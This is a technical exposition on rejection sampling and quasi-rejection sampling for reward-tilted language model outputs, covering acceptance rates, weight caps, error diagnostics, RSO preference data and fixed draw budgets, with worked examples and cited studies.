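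The average pass rate of a benchmark is a poor guide to the average number of draws per prompt. A prompt with pass rate p takes 1/p draws on average, and the mean of 1/p can be far larger than one over the mean of p. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 90 have a pass rate of 0.5, nine have 0.05, and one has 0.0005. The mean is then 23.6 draws per prompt, while one over the average pass rate of 0.45 is only about 2.2. The hardest prompt accounts for 85% of the expected draws.

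Real benchmarks have tails of this kind. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the probability of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the problems, it falls only as a power of k. They attribute the difference to the small fraction of problems with very low pass rates, which remain unsolved long after the others. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls like k^(−α) exactly when the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(α−1).

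This exponent also determines whether the mean number of draws across problems is finite. The mean of 1/p is an integral that behaves like ∫ p^(α−2) dp near zero, so it diverges if α is 1 or less. The expected number of draws for a randomly chosen problem is then infinite, even though it is finite for any particular solvable problem. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, call α < 1 the more common case for language models.

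They estimate α = 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At that exponent, ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by a factor of only 2.2. The fitted distribution has an infinite mean number of attempts, but the mean for any finite set of solvable problems is finite. That mean depends mostly on the few hardest problems and tends to rise as the set grows. Pass rates for the hardest problems are also the least certain, because the experiment recorded 100 attempts per problem, which gives little direct information about pass rates far below 0.01.

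An operator with many prompts can avoid using most of the attempts on a few of them by changing the order of the attempts. Meir and colleagues compare two orders. The first samples each problem until it is solved before moving to the next, which amounts to running an exact rejection sampler on each prompt in turn. Their alternative, Reset-and-Discard, attempts every unsolved problem once, drops the solved ones, and repeats. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the smaller of two Llama models had solved 81% of the problems after one round of Reset-and-Discard, against 34% after the same number of attempts in the first order. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a full run of a coding agent on a real software issue, Reset-and-Discard reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

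The new order doesn't change how many draws each prompt needs, so finishing every prompt takes the same total. It also doesn't change the distribution of accepted responses to a given prompt, because the number of trials is independent of the accepted response. The benefit comes from leaving the hardest prompts until last, but when the number of draws is limited, those prompts go unanswered more often.

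Reinforcement learning can raise the pass rate, but unevenly. Yang tested several reasoning models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. One base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, so a rejection sampler would need about nine draws for either. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The same pattern appeared in each half of the attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Across the models, most hard problems whose pass rates changed became easier, but the trained model failed every attempt at 2% to 3% of the problems that its base model could solve, usually because it kept giving the same wrong answer.

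Yang also found that token limits change the measured rates. On a separate set of 1,000 problems, an 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of one base model's responses, and a 32,000-token limit cut off 5.6%. Because a response that never reaches its answer counts as a failure, the pass rate, and therefore the number of draws needed for an exact sample, depends on both the model and its token limit.

### Drawing from a better proposal

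The base model need not supply the draws. A sampler can draw from any distribution q that gives some probability to every response the target can produce. It accepts y with probability proportional to π*(y)/q(y), scaled so that the largest acceptance probability is 1. The earlier proof carries over with q in place of π_ref, and the acceptance rate becomes

a = 1 / max_y [ π*(y)/q(y) ].

If q were equal to the target, the sampler would accept every draw.

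π_ref and q no longer cancel, so the sampler needs the token probabilities of every finished response under both models. It also needs an upper bound on the ratio π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/q(y), which is harder to find than a bound on the reward.

Different proposals give very different costs in the three-response example, where the target is 0.4375, 0.3125 and 0.25.

| Proposal q | A | B | C | Mean draws |
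|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Close to the target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Too much C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.4 |
| Too little C | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 250 |

A model trained hard for reward can be a poor proposal. The proposal with too much C has the highest average reward of the four, but it needs nearly as many draws per exact sample as the base model because it rarely produces A, which makes up 44% of the target distribution.

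A proposal that never produces C is even worse, because the largest ratio is then infinite and no valid bound exists. An operator who sets the bound from the largest ratio among the draws might not notice. If q gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the sampler accepts 96% of the draws and looks very efficient, but it returns A 58% of the time, B 42% of the time and C never. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of a good sample, and taking more draws from q won't reveal that C is missing.

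Small errors in a proposal also compound with response length. If the target's probability for a token can exceed the proposal's by up to 5%, the ratio for a 100-token response can reach 1.05^100, or about 130.

### Trained proposals for hard constraints

A trained model that matched the target exactly would remove the need for rejection, but an efficient one does not always exist for pass/fail targets. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, Kim and colleagues prove that there are a language model and a constraint, both efficient to evaluate, for which no efficient token-by-token model has the same distribution as the original model conditioned on passing.

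The construction uses a hard search problem. The original model generates an instance of the problem followed by a candidate solution, and the constraint checks whether the solution is correct. Conditioned on passing this check, an instance has positive probability exactly when it has a solution. If a token-by-token model matched this distribution, its next-token probabilities would give a fast way to decide whether any instance is solvable, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard.

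Even a simple constraint, such as banning one token, causes trouble in practice. Standard fine-tuning can make the token rare but never brings its probability to exactly zero. Removing the token from the options at every step enforces the ban, but it does not give the base model's distribution conditioned on the ban. Suppose a base model chooses between two openings with equal probability, and 99% of the texts with the first opening go on to use the banned token, while none with the second do. Conditioning on the token's absence gives the first opening a probability of about 1%, whereas removing the token at each step leaves it at 50%.

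Kim and colleagues therefore combine training with rejection in a method they call GUARD. They train a proposal q to approximate the target π*, then draw from q until a response satisfies the constraint. Every output satisfies the constraint, but the sampler does not correct for the difference between q and the base model. The outputs therefore follow q′, which is q conditioned on the constraint, rather than π*.

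A short identity relates the cost of this sampler to its error. Let a be the probability that a draw from q passes. For any passing response, q′(y) = q(y)/a, so log[π*(y)/q(y)] equals log[π*(y)/q′(y)] − log a. Averaging under the target gives

KL(π*‖q) = KL(π*‖q′) − log a.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing KL(π*‖q) in training limits both the error of the output and the number of draws needed to get it. If q is the base model, the output is exact and the whole divergence comes from the term for the number of draws. For the "amazing" constraint, the divergence is −log 0.0023, or about 6.1.

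They compared three ways to obtain the proposal. One prompts the model to satisfy the constraint. Another fine-tunes the model on base-model draws that passed. The third, distributional policy gradient, draws from the current proposal and updates it to reduce KL(π*‖q), so passing examples become more common during training. Starting the third method from the prompted model worked best. It raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416 for "amazing" and from 0.005 to 0.306 for the positive endings. For "amazing", it also had a higher acceptance rate and a lower KL(π*‖q′) than every fine-tuned proposal.

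Prompting alone produced a high acceptance rate for "amazing" but a distribution far from the target. The prompted model tended to put the word near the beginning of the text, while exact samples spread it fairly evenly. Its outputs were also less diverse, scoring 0.156 on a measure of overlap in five-word sequences, compared with 0.040 for the trained proposal and 0.032 for exact samples.

Training the proposal for "amazing" used 800,000 draws, enough to produce about 1,840 exact samples by plain rejection from the base model. Training therefore reduces the total number of draws only for someone who needs more samples than that, and the trained proposal's samples are still approximate.

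An exact sampler with the same proposal would have an acceptance rate of one over the largest π*/q, not 0.416, because it would also have to correct for the ratio of the base model's probability to the proposal's. A small KL does not limit that maximum, for the same reason that response D could raise the number of draws in the example without changing its KL. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Metropolis–Hastings that uses the trained model as its proposal and converges to the exact target, but found it too slow to be practical.

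### Proposals from a smaller model

A better proposal saves draws. A smaller model can save compute in another way, by making each draw cheaper. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, draw from a small model π_S in order to approximate the tilt of a larger base model. They rewrite the target as a tilt of the small model:

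π*(y) = π_S(y) · exp( r(y)/β + log[π_ref(y)/π_S(y)] ) / Z.

The extra term corrects for sampling from the small model instead of the large one. After the small model generates the text, the large model computes the text's probability in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text token by token with the large model.

The method works on one reasoning step at a time. The small model proposes n versions of the next step, and the algorithm picks one with probability proportional to the exponential factor above. It keeps this step if the corrected reward, r + β·log(π_ref/π_S), is at least 0.5. Otherwise the large model generates n versions, and the algorithm picks one of those using only their rewards.

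The algorithm always chooses from a fixed number of candidates, so it is not exact rejection sampling. Geuter and colleagues prove that the version without the threshold approaches the target as n grows, provided that the ratio π_ref/π_S is bounded. They argue that it is bounded because a model sampled at a positive temperature gives every text of limited length some probability, but the ratio can still be enormous. The reward also increases the number of candidates needed. With the settings in their experiments (β = 0.05, and rewards between 0 and 1), the proof requires more than 10^17 candidates per step to guarantee a KL of at most 1, even if the two models are identical. The experiments used at most 256, so the evidence that the method works with that few candidates comes from the benchmarks, not the theorem.

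On five sets of mathematics and science problems, the method was more accurate than choosing among the small model's steps by reward alone, and it approached the accuracy of choosing among the large model's steps in the same way. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model proposing steps for a 14-billion-parameter one, it cut the time per problem by up to 28%. The algorithm kept between 77% and 92% of the small model's selected steps, depending on the models and on n. These percentages are the share of steps that passed the threshold after being selected from n candidates, which is different from the acceptance rate 1/max(π*/q) of an exact sampler.

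The correction sometimes rejects a mathematically correct step because its wording is unlikely under the large model. This is intended when sampling from π*, which depends on the large model's probabilities as well as the reward, but it wastes compute if only the right answer matters.

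## What happens when the bound on the weights is too low?

If a response's raw weight is above the bound B, the acceptance rule gives it a probability above 1, so the sampler can only accept it every time it is drawn. The output is then no longer exact, but the error can be tiny and the sampler can need far fewer draws, so some methods set the bound too low on purpose.

We call a bound used in this way a cap, and write M for the cap on the weight w. The sampler accepts y with probability min(w(y)/M, 1). Since the operator doesn't know Z, the program compares the raw weight with the raw cap ZM. We assume for now that the number of draws is unlimited. Limiting it is a different truncation, with its own error.

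### The distribution of the accepted responses

In a single trial, the probability that the base model produces y and the sampler accepts it is π_ref(y)·min(w(y), M)/M. The weights average 1 under the base model, and the cap removes the part of each weight above M. The average of the removed part is the clipping excess,

E_M = E_{π_ref}[ max(w(y) − M, 0) ],

so the capped weights average 1 − E_M. The acceptance rate is therefore (1 − E_M)/M, and the accepted responses follow

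π_M(y) = π_ref(y) · min(w(y), M) / (1 − E_M).

With an exponential tilt, capping the weights gives the exact tilted distribution for a capped reward. If the cap is exp(b/β), the weight exp(r/β) becomes exp(min(r, b)/β). A sampler whose bound is too low therefore treats every reward above b as if it were b, and responses with rewards above b keep the same odds relative to each other as under the base model.

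The ratio π_M(y)/π*(y) shows which responses lose probability. For every response with a weight w of at most M, the ratio is 1/(1 − E_M), so these responses gain probability. For a response with a larger weight, the ratio is M/(w(1 − E_M)), so the response loses probability once w exceeds M/(1 − E_M). The responses that lose probability are therefore the ones whose probability the tilt was supposed to raise most, and they are often rare under the base model.

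The clipping excess also bounds the total error. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026), in *Uniform Race*, prove this by writing the target as a mixture. With probability 1 − E_M the target draws from π_M, and with probability E_M from the distribution R of the removed part, which gives probability only to responses above the cap. Subtracting π_M from this mixture leaves E_M·(R − π_M), so

TV(π_M, π*) = E_M · TV(R, π_M) ≤ E_M.

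The table applies these formulas to the three-response example.

| Raw cap | M | Acceptance probabilities (A, B, C) | Accepted distribution (A, B, C) | Acceptance rate | E_M | TV error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1/8, 1/4, 1 | 0.438, 0.313, 0.250 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 0.500, 0.357, 0.143 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1/2, 1, 1 | 0.538, 0.385, 0.077 | 0.65 | 0.1875 | 0.173 |
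| 1 | 0.625 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.700, 0.250, 0.050 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.2625 |

At a raw cap of 4, the sampler needs 2.9 draws per output instead of 5, and C falls from 25% of the outputs to 14%. A and B keep their correct ratio of 7 to 5. At a raw cap of 1, the sampler accepts every draw, so its outputs follow the base model's distribution.

The loss on the objective J is β·KL(π_M‖π*). No response is more than 1/(1 − E_M) times as likely under π_M as under π*, so the loss is at most β·log[1/(1 − E_M)]. At a raw cap of 4 and β = 1, this bound is 0.134, and the actual loss is 0.035 out of a maximum of 0.47.

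The cap was a poor tradeoff for C, which makes up a quarter of the target. It is a much better one for response D from the previous section, which raised the mean number of draws from 5 to 625. A raw cap of 8 brings the mean back to 5, with a clipping excess of only 0.0006. However, D falls from about one output in 1,600 to one in 200,000. Whether that matters depends on what D is, which TV doesn't measure.

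The average coverage C gives a simple guide to how high the cap has to be. Because (w − 2M)² is never negative, w − M is at most w²/(4M), and averaging under the base model gives

E_M ≤ C/(4M).

A cap of C/(4ε) therefore keeps the error below ε, no matter how large the largest weight is. With response D included, C is 2.30, so a cap of about 58 guarantees an error of at most 0.01.

The method predates its use with language models. *Quantum Inspired Training for Boltzmann Machines* (2015) describes rejection sampling with a constant that is deliberately too low, so the sampler always accepts configurations whose weights exceed it. A lemma in the paper shows that the proposal closest to the target in an order-2 divergence, which rises with C, also minimises an upper bound on the sampling error. Huang and colleagues credit Block and Polyanskiy with the first analysis in terms of E_M.

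### Quasi-rejection sampling

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, used the cap to trade sample quality for speed. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling (QRS), draws y from a proposal q and accepts it with probability min(v(y)/K, 1), where K is the raw cap ZM and v(y) is the target's unnormalised score, such as π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), divided by q(y). The paper calls the raw cap β, which is unrelated to the temperature β used here. If q is the base model, v is the raw weight as before. For another proposal, the formulas above still hold with q in place of π_ref.

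Capping alone was not new. The paper itself cites rejection control, a technique from 1998 that produces the same accepted distribution. Eikema and colleagues added a way to estimate the error. The sampler knows π_M(y) for every response up to a normaliser, whereas the output probabilities of a Metropolis–Hastings sampler are usually out of reach. An operator can therefore draw N responses from q, compute their values v_i, and estimate everything by averaging over them:

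Z ≈ average of v_i, acceptance rate ≈ average of min(v_i/K, 1).

Dividing v_i and K by the estimate of Z gives estimated weights w_i and a cap M, and then

1 − E_M ≈ average of min(w_i, M),

TV(π_M, π*) ≈ ½ · average of | w_i − min(w_i, M)/(1 − E_M) |,

KL(π*‖π_M) ≈ log(1 − E_M) + average of w_i · log max(w_i/M, 1).

An operator can use the same batch of draws to estimate the error and the acceptance rate for every cap K, because the draws don't depend on K. The operator can then plot the estimated error against the acceptance rate and choose K before running the sampler.

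The journal version, *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics* (2022), extends the estimates to f-divergences, a family that includes TV and both directions of KL. Eikema's doctoral thesis, *A Sampling-Based Exploration of Neural Text Generation Models* (2026), states that raising the cap never increases the f-divergence between the target and the output. It also states that the TV error is at most the target probability of the responses with weights above the cap, so the error goes to zero as the cap rises, even if the weights have no upper limit.

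That second bound is looser than E_M because it includes the whole target probability of each clipped response, not just the part removed by clipping. In the example with a raw cap of 7.9, responses with weights above the cap have a total target probability of 0.25, but E_M is 0.003.

Eikema samples from a Poisson distribution with mean 11 by drawing from one with mean 10. The weight of the number x is 1.1^x/e, which grows without limit, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. Capping the weights at 3.5 gives an approximate sampler that accepts about 30% of the draws and has a TV error of about 0.0001.

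### Results on text

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and required every text to contain a given word. The proposal was a version of the model trained to approximate the target. A second task was to generate biographies of scientists, half of them women, from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 1.8% of that model's biographies were about scientists, and 0.14% were about women scientists.

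| Target | Exact rate from the base model | QRS acceptance rate | Estimated TV | Estimated KL(π*‖π_M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.0025 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | | 0.0078 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | | 0.0012 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Contains "Wikileaks" | 0.00015 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | | 0.0085 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| | | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Scientists, half women | at most 0.0028 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
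| | | 0.0071 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | | 0.0013 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The second column is the rate at which plain rejection from the base model would give exact samples. For "Wikileaks", QRS is more than 50 times faster than plain rejection at an error of 0.07. The benefit is smaller for "amazing". At an error of 0.01, QRS accepts about one draw in 800, whereas plain rejection accepts one in 400 and has no error. QRS is therefore worth using for "amazing" only if an error of several percentage points is acceptable.

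The biographies came close to the requested mix of scientists and women well before the error vanished, so both shares can look almost right while the texts still differ from the target in other ways. With the trained proposal alone, 69% of the biographies were about scientists and 27% were about women, and the TV from the target was 0.7. At an acceptance rate of 0.01, the shares were 99.9% and 48.4%, and the TV was about 0.1. At 0.001, the shares were 99.8% and 49.5%.

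Eikema and colleagues also used prompted versions of GPT-2 as proposals. At a TV of 0.3, some had ten times the base model's acceptance rate, but the trained proposal did better than any of them.

A comparison on "amazing" shows why an estimate of TV is useful. Eikema ran a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that made local edits to a text, restarting it after 1,000 steps for each output. The share of these texts with a line break was far from the target's. The difference in any event's probability is a lower bound on TV, so the sampler's TV was at least 0.28, compared with an estimated 0.01 for QRS at the same number of draws per output. Two other measures did not reveal this error, since every text contained "amazing" and the texts were on average more predictable under GPT-2 than those from QRS. When the Metropolis–Hastings sampler drew whole texts from the trained proposal instead, the line-break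 test showed no large error, and the other measures were close to those of QRS.

### How far to trust the estimates

The estimated acceptance rate is reliable. It is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most √(a/N), where a is the true rate and N is the number of draws. For a true rate of 0.001 and a million draws, this bound is about 3% of the true rate.

The estimated error is less dependable because it relies on Z, and a few responses with very large weights can make up much of Z. Suppose an operator in the three-response example makes 20 pilot draws from the base model. With probability 0.95^20, or 36%, C doesn't appear. The largest raw weight in the batch is then at most 2, so at a raw cap of 2 the estimates of E_M, TV and KL are all exactly zero. The true TV is 0.173, but the operator can't tell from the batch that the estimates are wrong.

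Resampling the same draws to get error bars, as Eikema does with 5,000 bootstrap rounds, can't reveal the problem either, because no resample contains a response that the batch lacks. Eikema acknowledges this and calls it an "estimation circularity", because the variance estimates used to judge how reliable Z is come from the same draws that may have missed the heavy responses.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015). Importance sampling, which the QRS estimates use, estimates an average under one distribution by weighting draws from another. People commonly stop sampling when the estimated variance falls below a tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is likely to happen by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. They conclude that a diagnostic is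 unlikely to work if it relies on an accurate importance-sampling estimate.

The number of draws that the estimates need is roughly exp(KL(π*‖q)). *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the precise result. Write D for this KL. With exp(D + t) draws, the average relative error of the estimate of Z is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2·√P( log w > D + t/2 ),

where P is the probability under the target. With exp(D − t) draws the estimate is likely to be far too low, provided that log w is usually close to its average. The size of D explains why a test on the two Poisson distributions was so encouraging. The estimates there had almost no bias with only 100 draws, but exp(D) for that pair is just 1.05. For the random strings of 100 bits in the previous section, it is 66,000.

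The largest observed weights can give some warning. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021) fits a curve to them to estimate a tail index k, which is higher when extreme weights are more common. The number of draws needed for a reliable estimate grows like exp(k/(1 − k)²). This is 7 at k = 0.5, about 2,400 at k = 0.7 and 10^39 at k = 0.9, and the paper treats anything above 0.7 as usually infeasible. Because the method extrapolates from weights already seen, it would probably miss an isolated response like D, whose weight is over 100 times the next largest.

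A more reliable check is to estimate Z from a second source of draws. When the target requires a word, Z is the fraction of the base model's texts that contain it. In a million GPT-2 texts, that fraction was 0.0025 for "amazing" and 0.00015 for "Wikileaks", close to the 0.0025 and 0.00014 estimated from the trained proposal. If the proposal had missed a large part of the target, its estimates would have been much too low.

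The same check is possible for other scores if the raw weights have a known upper limit B. Eikema puts B at 304,868 for the biographies and, using a general bound on the variance, concludes that a formal guarantee would take at least 10^12 draws. That seems too pessimistic, because a number between 0 and B with mean Z has a variance of at most Z(B − Z). The relative standard deviation of the estimate of Z from N draws is therefore at most √(C∞/N). With the estimated Z of about 800, C∞ is around 380, and a million draws from the base model would bring the relative standard deviation down to 2%. This guarantee is practical only when C∞ is moderate, and exact samples from the base model are then practical too. But the guarantee needs computing only once per target, so a faster sampler can still save compute overall if it produces many outputs.

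Raising the cap cannot recover responses that the proposal never produces. Eikema's paraphrasing experiment drew from a translation model restricted to the 30 most probable tokens at each step, so some valid paraphrases had probability zero. Raising the cap can therefore reduce the true TV only to the total probability of those paraphrases under the target. For one of the three test sentences, the estimated TV was near zero, but the estimate excludes any paraphrases the restriction removed. The acceptance rate was also only one in 100,000, so the million draws behind each estimate yielded about ten accepted texts.

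### Taking the bound from the sample

An operator who doesn't know the largest weight may use the largest one seen so far as the bound. The 2021 paper on QRS mentions an earlier method of this kind, empirical supremum rejection sampling (2002), which raises the bound whenever a draw exceeds it. The paper also proposes its own version for building a batch of texts. A draw passes the raw cap K when v divided by its uniform random number u is above K, so the program stores v/u with each accepted text. When a heavier draw raises the cap, the program corrects its earlier acceptances by removing the stored texts that no longer pass. The operator sets a minimum acceptance rate to keep the cap from rising too far. Even with these corrections, the cap is too low until the heaviest responses are drawn.

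Liu and colleagues used a bound of this kind to build training data. Their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), belongs to a family that trains a language model on pairs of responses labelled with the better one. The best-known member, direct preference optimisation (DPO), usually takes its pairs from an existing dataset, whatever models wrote the responses. Liu and colleagues argue that the pairs should come from π*, since that is the distribution the training is trying to estimate. For each prompt the procedure is:

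1. Draw 64 candidate responses from the base model and score them with a reward model trained on human preferences.
2. Find the largest reward among the remaining candidates, r_max.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), removing the accepted ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are eight accepted responses.
5. Pair the eight, let the reward model label the better response in each pair, and train on the labelled pairs.

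To see what a bound from the sample does to exactness, take a simpler version that draws N candidates, uses their largest raw weight as the bound, and returns the first response accepted. Let y* be the response with the largest raw weight of all. If y* is among the candidates, the bound is correct. If not, the procedure can't return it. It therefore returns y* exactly when an exact sampler, given the same N draws, would accept something and y* came first. The number of trials and the accepted response are independent in an exact sampler, so the probability of returning y* is

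π*(y*) · [ 1 − (1 − 1/C∞)^N ].

This is below the target for every finite N if C∞ is above 1. In the three-response example, two candidates give A a probability of 0.58, B 0.33 and C 0.09, while C's target is 0.25. With 64 candidates, C's probability is correct to six decimal places. But if response D is also possible, C∞ is 625, and 64 candidates give D only a tenth of its target probability.

RSO departs further from π* because it keeps only eight of the 64 candidates. The average number of copies of y among 64 draws is 64·π_ref(y), so the average share of y among the eight kept can't exceed 8·π_ref(y). No method of choosing eight from 64 can therefore reproduce a target that gives any response a weight above 8. At the β of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues used, raising the chance that a response beats the baseline from 50% to 74% is enough to multiply its raw weight by 8. They prove that the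 accepted responses follow π* as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but this doesn't guarantee a close match with 64.

RSO nevertheless improved the trained models. Liu and colleagues tested it on summarizing Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, with policies of 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which another language model, PaLM 2-L, preferred the trained model's response to the reference text. All rows use DPO's loss.

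| Source of the training pairs | Summaries, 770M | Dialogue, 770M | Summaries, 11B | Dialogue, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing preference dataset | 67.7 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 52.8 |
| Base model, no rejection | 69.0 | 39.6 | 85.7 | 66.8 |
| Base model with rejection (RSO) | 71.9 | 41.0 | 86.0 | 70.3 |

In dialogue, most of the gain came from letting the model generate its own pairs. The rejection step added 1.4 points for the smaller policy and 3.5 for the larger. In summaries, it added 2.8 and 0.3 points respectively. Human raters, who chose the best of three responses, favoured the rejection step more clearly. With the smaller policies, they picked RSO for summaries 48% of the time, against 21% for the existing dataset and 10% for pairs from the base model without rejection. For dialogue, they picked RSO 31% of the time, against 15% for the existing dataset and 22% for the pairs without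 rejection.

The strength of the tilt also affected the results. Of the β values 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, 0.5 scored best under the reward model on summaries. A moderate tilt therefore did better than selecting purely by reward, since β = 0 keeps the eight highest-scoring candidates. But the advantage over other ways of favouring high rewards was small. Training on all 64 candidates in a knockout tournament, where high-scoring responses appear in more pairs, reached 71.1% on summaries, compared with 71.9% for RSO.

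These results concern the usefulness of the training pairs, and they come from 2023 experiments with models that are small by current standards. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how close the accepted responses were to π*, so we can't tell from the win rates whether a more accurate sampler would have trained a better model. Later work has looked for guarantees that don't depend on finding a good bound. Shin and colleagues point out that the best cap may depend on weights that never appear among the observed draws, and they replace the cap with a selection rule.

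## What is lost by stopping after a fixed number of draws?

The samplers described so far run until they accept a response. In practice, an operator sets a budget of N draws, and the sampler has to stop there even if it has rejected every one. A smaller budget makes it more likely that the sampler accepts nothing, but unlike a cap on the weights, it doesn't change the odds among the accepted responses.

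With a valid bound, meaning that M is at least the largest weight C∞, the sampler accepts each draw with probability 1/M. The probability that all N draws fail is

φ = (1 − 1/M)^N ≤ exp(−N/M),

so N = M·log(1/δ) draws are enough to keep the failure probability at or below δ. A failure rate of 1% takes 4.6M draws and a rate of one in a million takes 13.8M, so tripling the budget makes failures 10,000 times rarer. Rohatgi and colleagues call whole-response rejection sampling exact, but add in a footnote that, strictly, it reaches an error of ε in a time that grows with log(1/ε).

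In the three-response example, M is 5, and a sampler with a budget of 10 draws fails in 10.7% of runs. With a budget of 20, it fails in 1.2%. The budget only slightly lowers the mean number of draws, which is M(1 − φ), where φ is the failure rate. This mean is 4.5 for a budget of 10 and 5 with no limit. The budget benefits the operator by capping the longest runs.

A limit on the number of draws also makes a loose bound harmful. Without a limit, a loose bound only requires more draws, but with a limit of ten, using a raw bound of 16 instead of 8 raises the failure rate from 10.7% to 35%.

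### What to return after a failure

The number of trials is independent of the accepted response, so the runs that succeed still follow π*. If F is the distribution of the fallback, the output follows the mixture (1 − φ)·π* + φ·F, and its error is

TV = φ · TV(F, π*).

The table compares four fallbacks in the example with a raw bound of 8 and a budget of 10.

| Fallback | Probabilities of A, B, C | TV of the fallback from π* | TV of the output from π* |
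|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the base model | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.2625 | 0.028 |
| Rejected draw, chosen at random | 0.77, 0.23, 0 | 0.328 | 0.035 |
| Rejected draw with the highest reward | 0.07, 0.93, 0 | 0.618 | 0.066 |
| Abstention | none | 1 | 0.107 |

When every draw is rejected, Block and Polyanskiy return one of them at random. This is worse than returning a fresh draw, because the sampler accepts every C, so a rejected draw is never C. But the comparison slightly favors the fresh draw, because it is an eleventh draw. For the same number of draws, the two fallbacks are equivalent. Testing ten draws and falling back on a rejected one gives the same output distribution as testing nine and returning the tenth without a test.

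If every draw is rejected, returning the best of them raises the average reward but nearly doubles the error, because that draw is almost always B.

The fresh draw lowers the objective J only slightly. At β = 1, J falls by 0.002 from its maximum of 0.47. When the failure rate φ is small, the loss is roughly proportional to φ², so halving φ cuts the loss to about a quarter.

Stopping after a fixed number of draws is a bigger problem for pass/fail targets, because every rejected draw fails the test, and so does almost every fresh draw if the pass rate is low. In the earlier test of stories without the letter "e", a budget of 1,000 draws would end without a pass 55% of the time. A fresh draw would then almost certainly contain an "e", so the sampler would have to abstain to be sure of not breaking the constraint.

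Abstention has the largest TV in the table because its probability under π* is zero, so the whole failure rate counts as error. The answers the sampler does return still follow π* exactly. Which fallback is better depends on whether a missing answer does more harm than one from the wrong distribution, and TV doesn't measure that.

Even when every answer is an exact sample, the set of answered prompts can be unrepresentative. With a budget of 100 draws and the tightest valid bound, a prompt with C∞ = 5 almost never fails, while a prompt with C∞ = 625 fails 85% of the time. The answered prompts are then mostly those on which the base model is already close to the target.

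### Choosing the cap for a given budget

When the budget is small, lowering the cap below C∞ can reduce the total error. It distorts the accepted responses but produces fewer failures. With a cap M, the sampler accepts each draw with probability (1 − E_M)/M, where E_M is the clipping excess, and the accepted responses are within E_M of the target in TV. Adding the probability of failure gives

TV ≤ E_M + exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M) ≤ 2E_M + exp(−N/M).

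The second step accounts for clipping making some draws less likely to be accepted. If E_M is below one half, this raises the exponential term by less than E_M. If E_M is one half or more, the final bound is at least 1 and holds trivially.

Raising the cap M reduces the clipping excess but makes failure more likely. The table gives the exact TV distance in the example when the fallback is a fresh draw.

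| Budget N | Raw cap 8 | Raw cap 4 | Raw cap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.193 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.108 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.173 |

Of these three caps, the lowest is best for one draw, the middle one for two draws and the valid bound for five or more. The error in each column levels off at the error caused by its cap, so extra draws help only if the cap rises with the number of draws.

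A cap helps much more when a rare response has a huge weight. Response D, introduced earlier, raises C∞ to 625. With 100 draws and a valid bound, the sampler falls back on a fresh draw 85% of the time, and the total variation distance (TV) is 0.22. With a raw cap of 8, it almost never falls back, and the TV is at most 0.0006.

The average coverage C gives a general rule for the cap. Since E_M is at most C/(4M), setting M = N/log(N/C) for a budget well above C yields

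TV ≤ (C/N) · [1 + ½·log(N/C)].

The error therefore falls almost in proportion to 1/N, no matter how large the largest weight is. With D included, C is 2.30, so 1,000 draws guarantee an error below 0.01.

A proof in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) sets the cap according to the number of draws. The paper's method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses and uses a preference model to estimate how often people would prefer each response to each of the others. It then computes probabilities for choosing among the N responses so that, according to the preference model, none of them beats the random choice more than half the time. To show that this choice also does well against responses outside the batch, the proof uses a hypothetical rejection sampler that tries to produce the strongest opponent from N − 1 draws. The sampler's cap M is (N − 1)/log(4/ε²), where ε is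 the root-mean-square error of the preference model, so exp(−(N − 1)/M) equals ε²/4.

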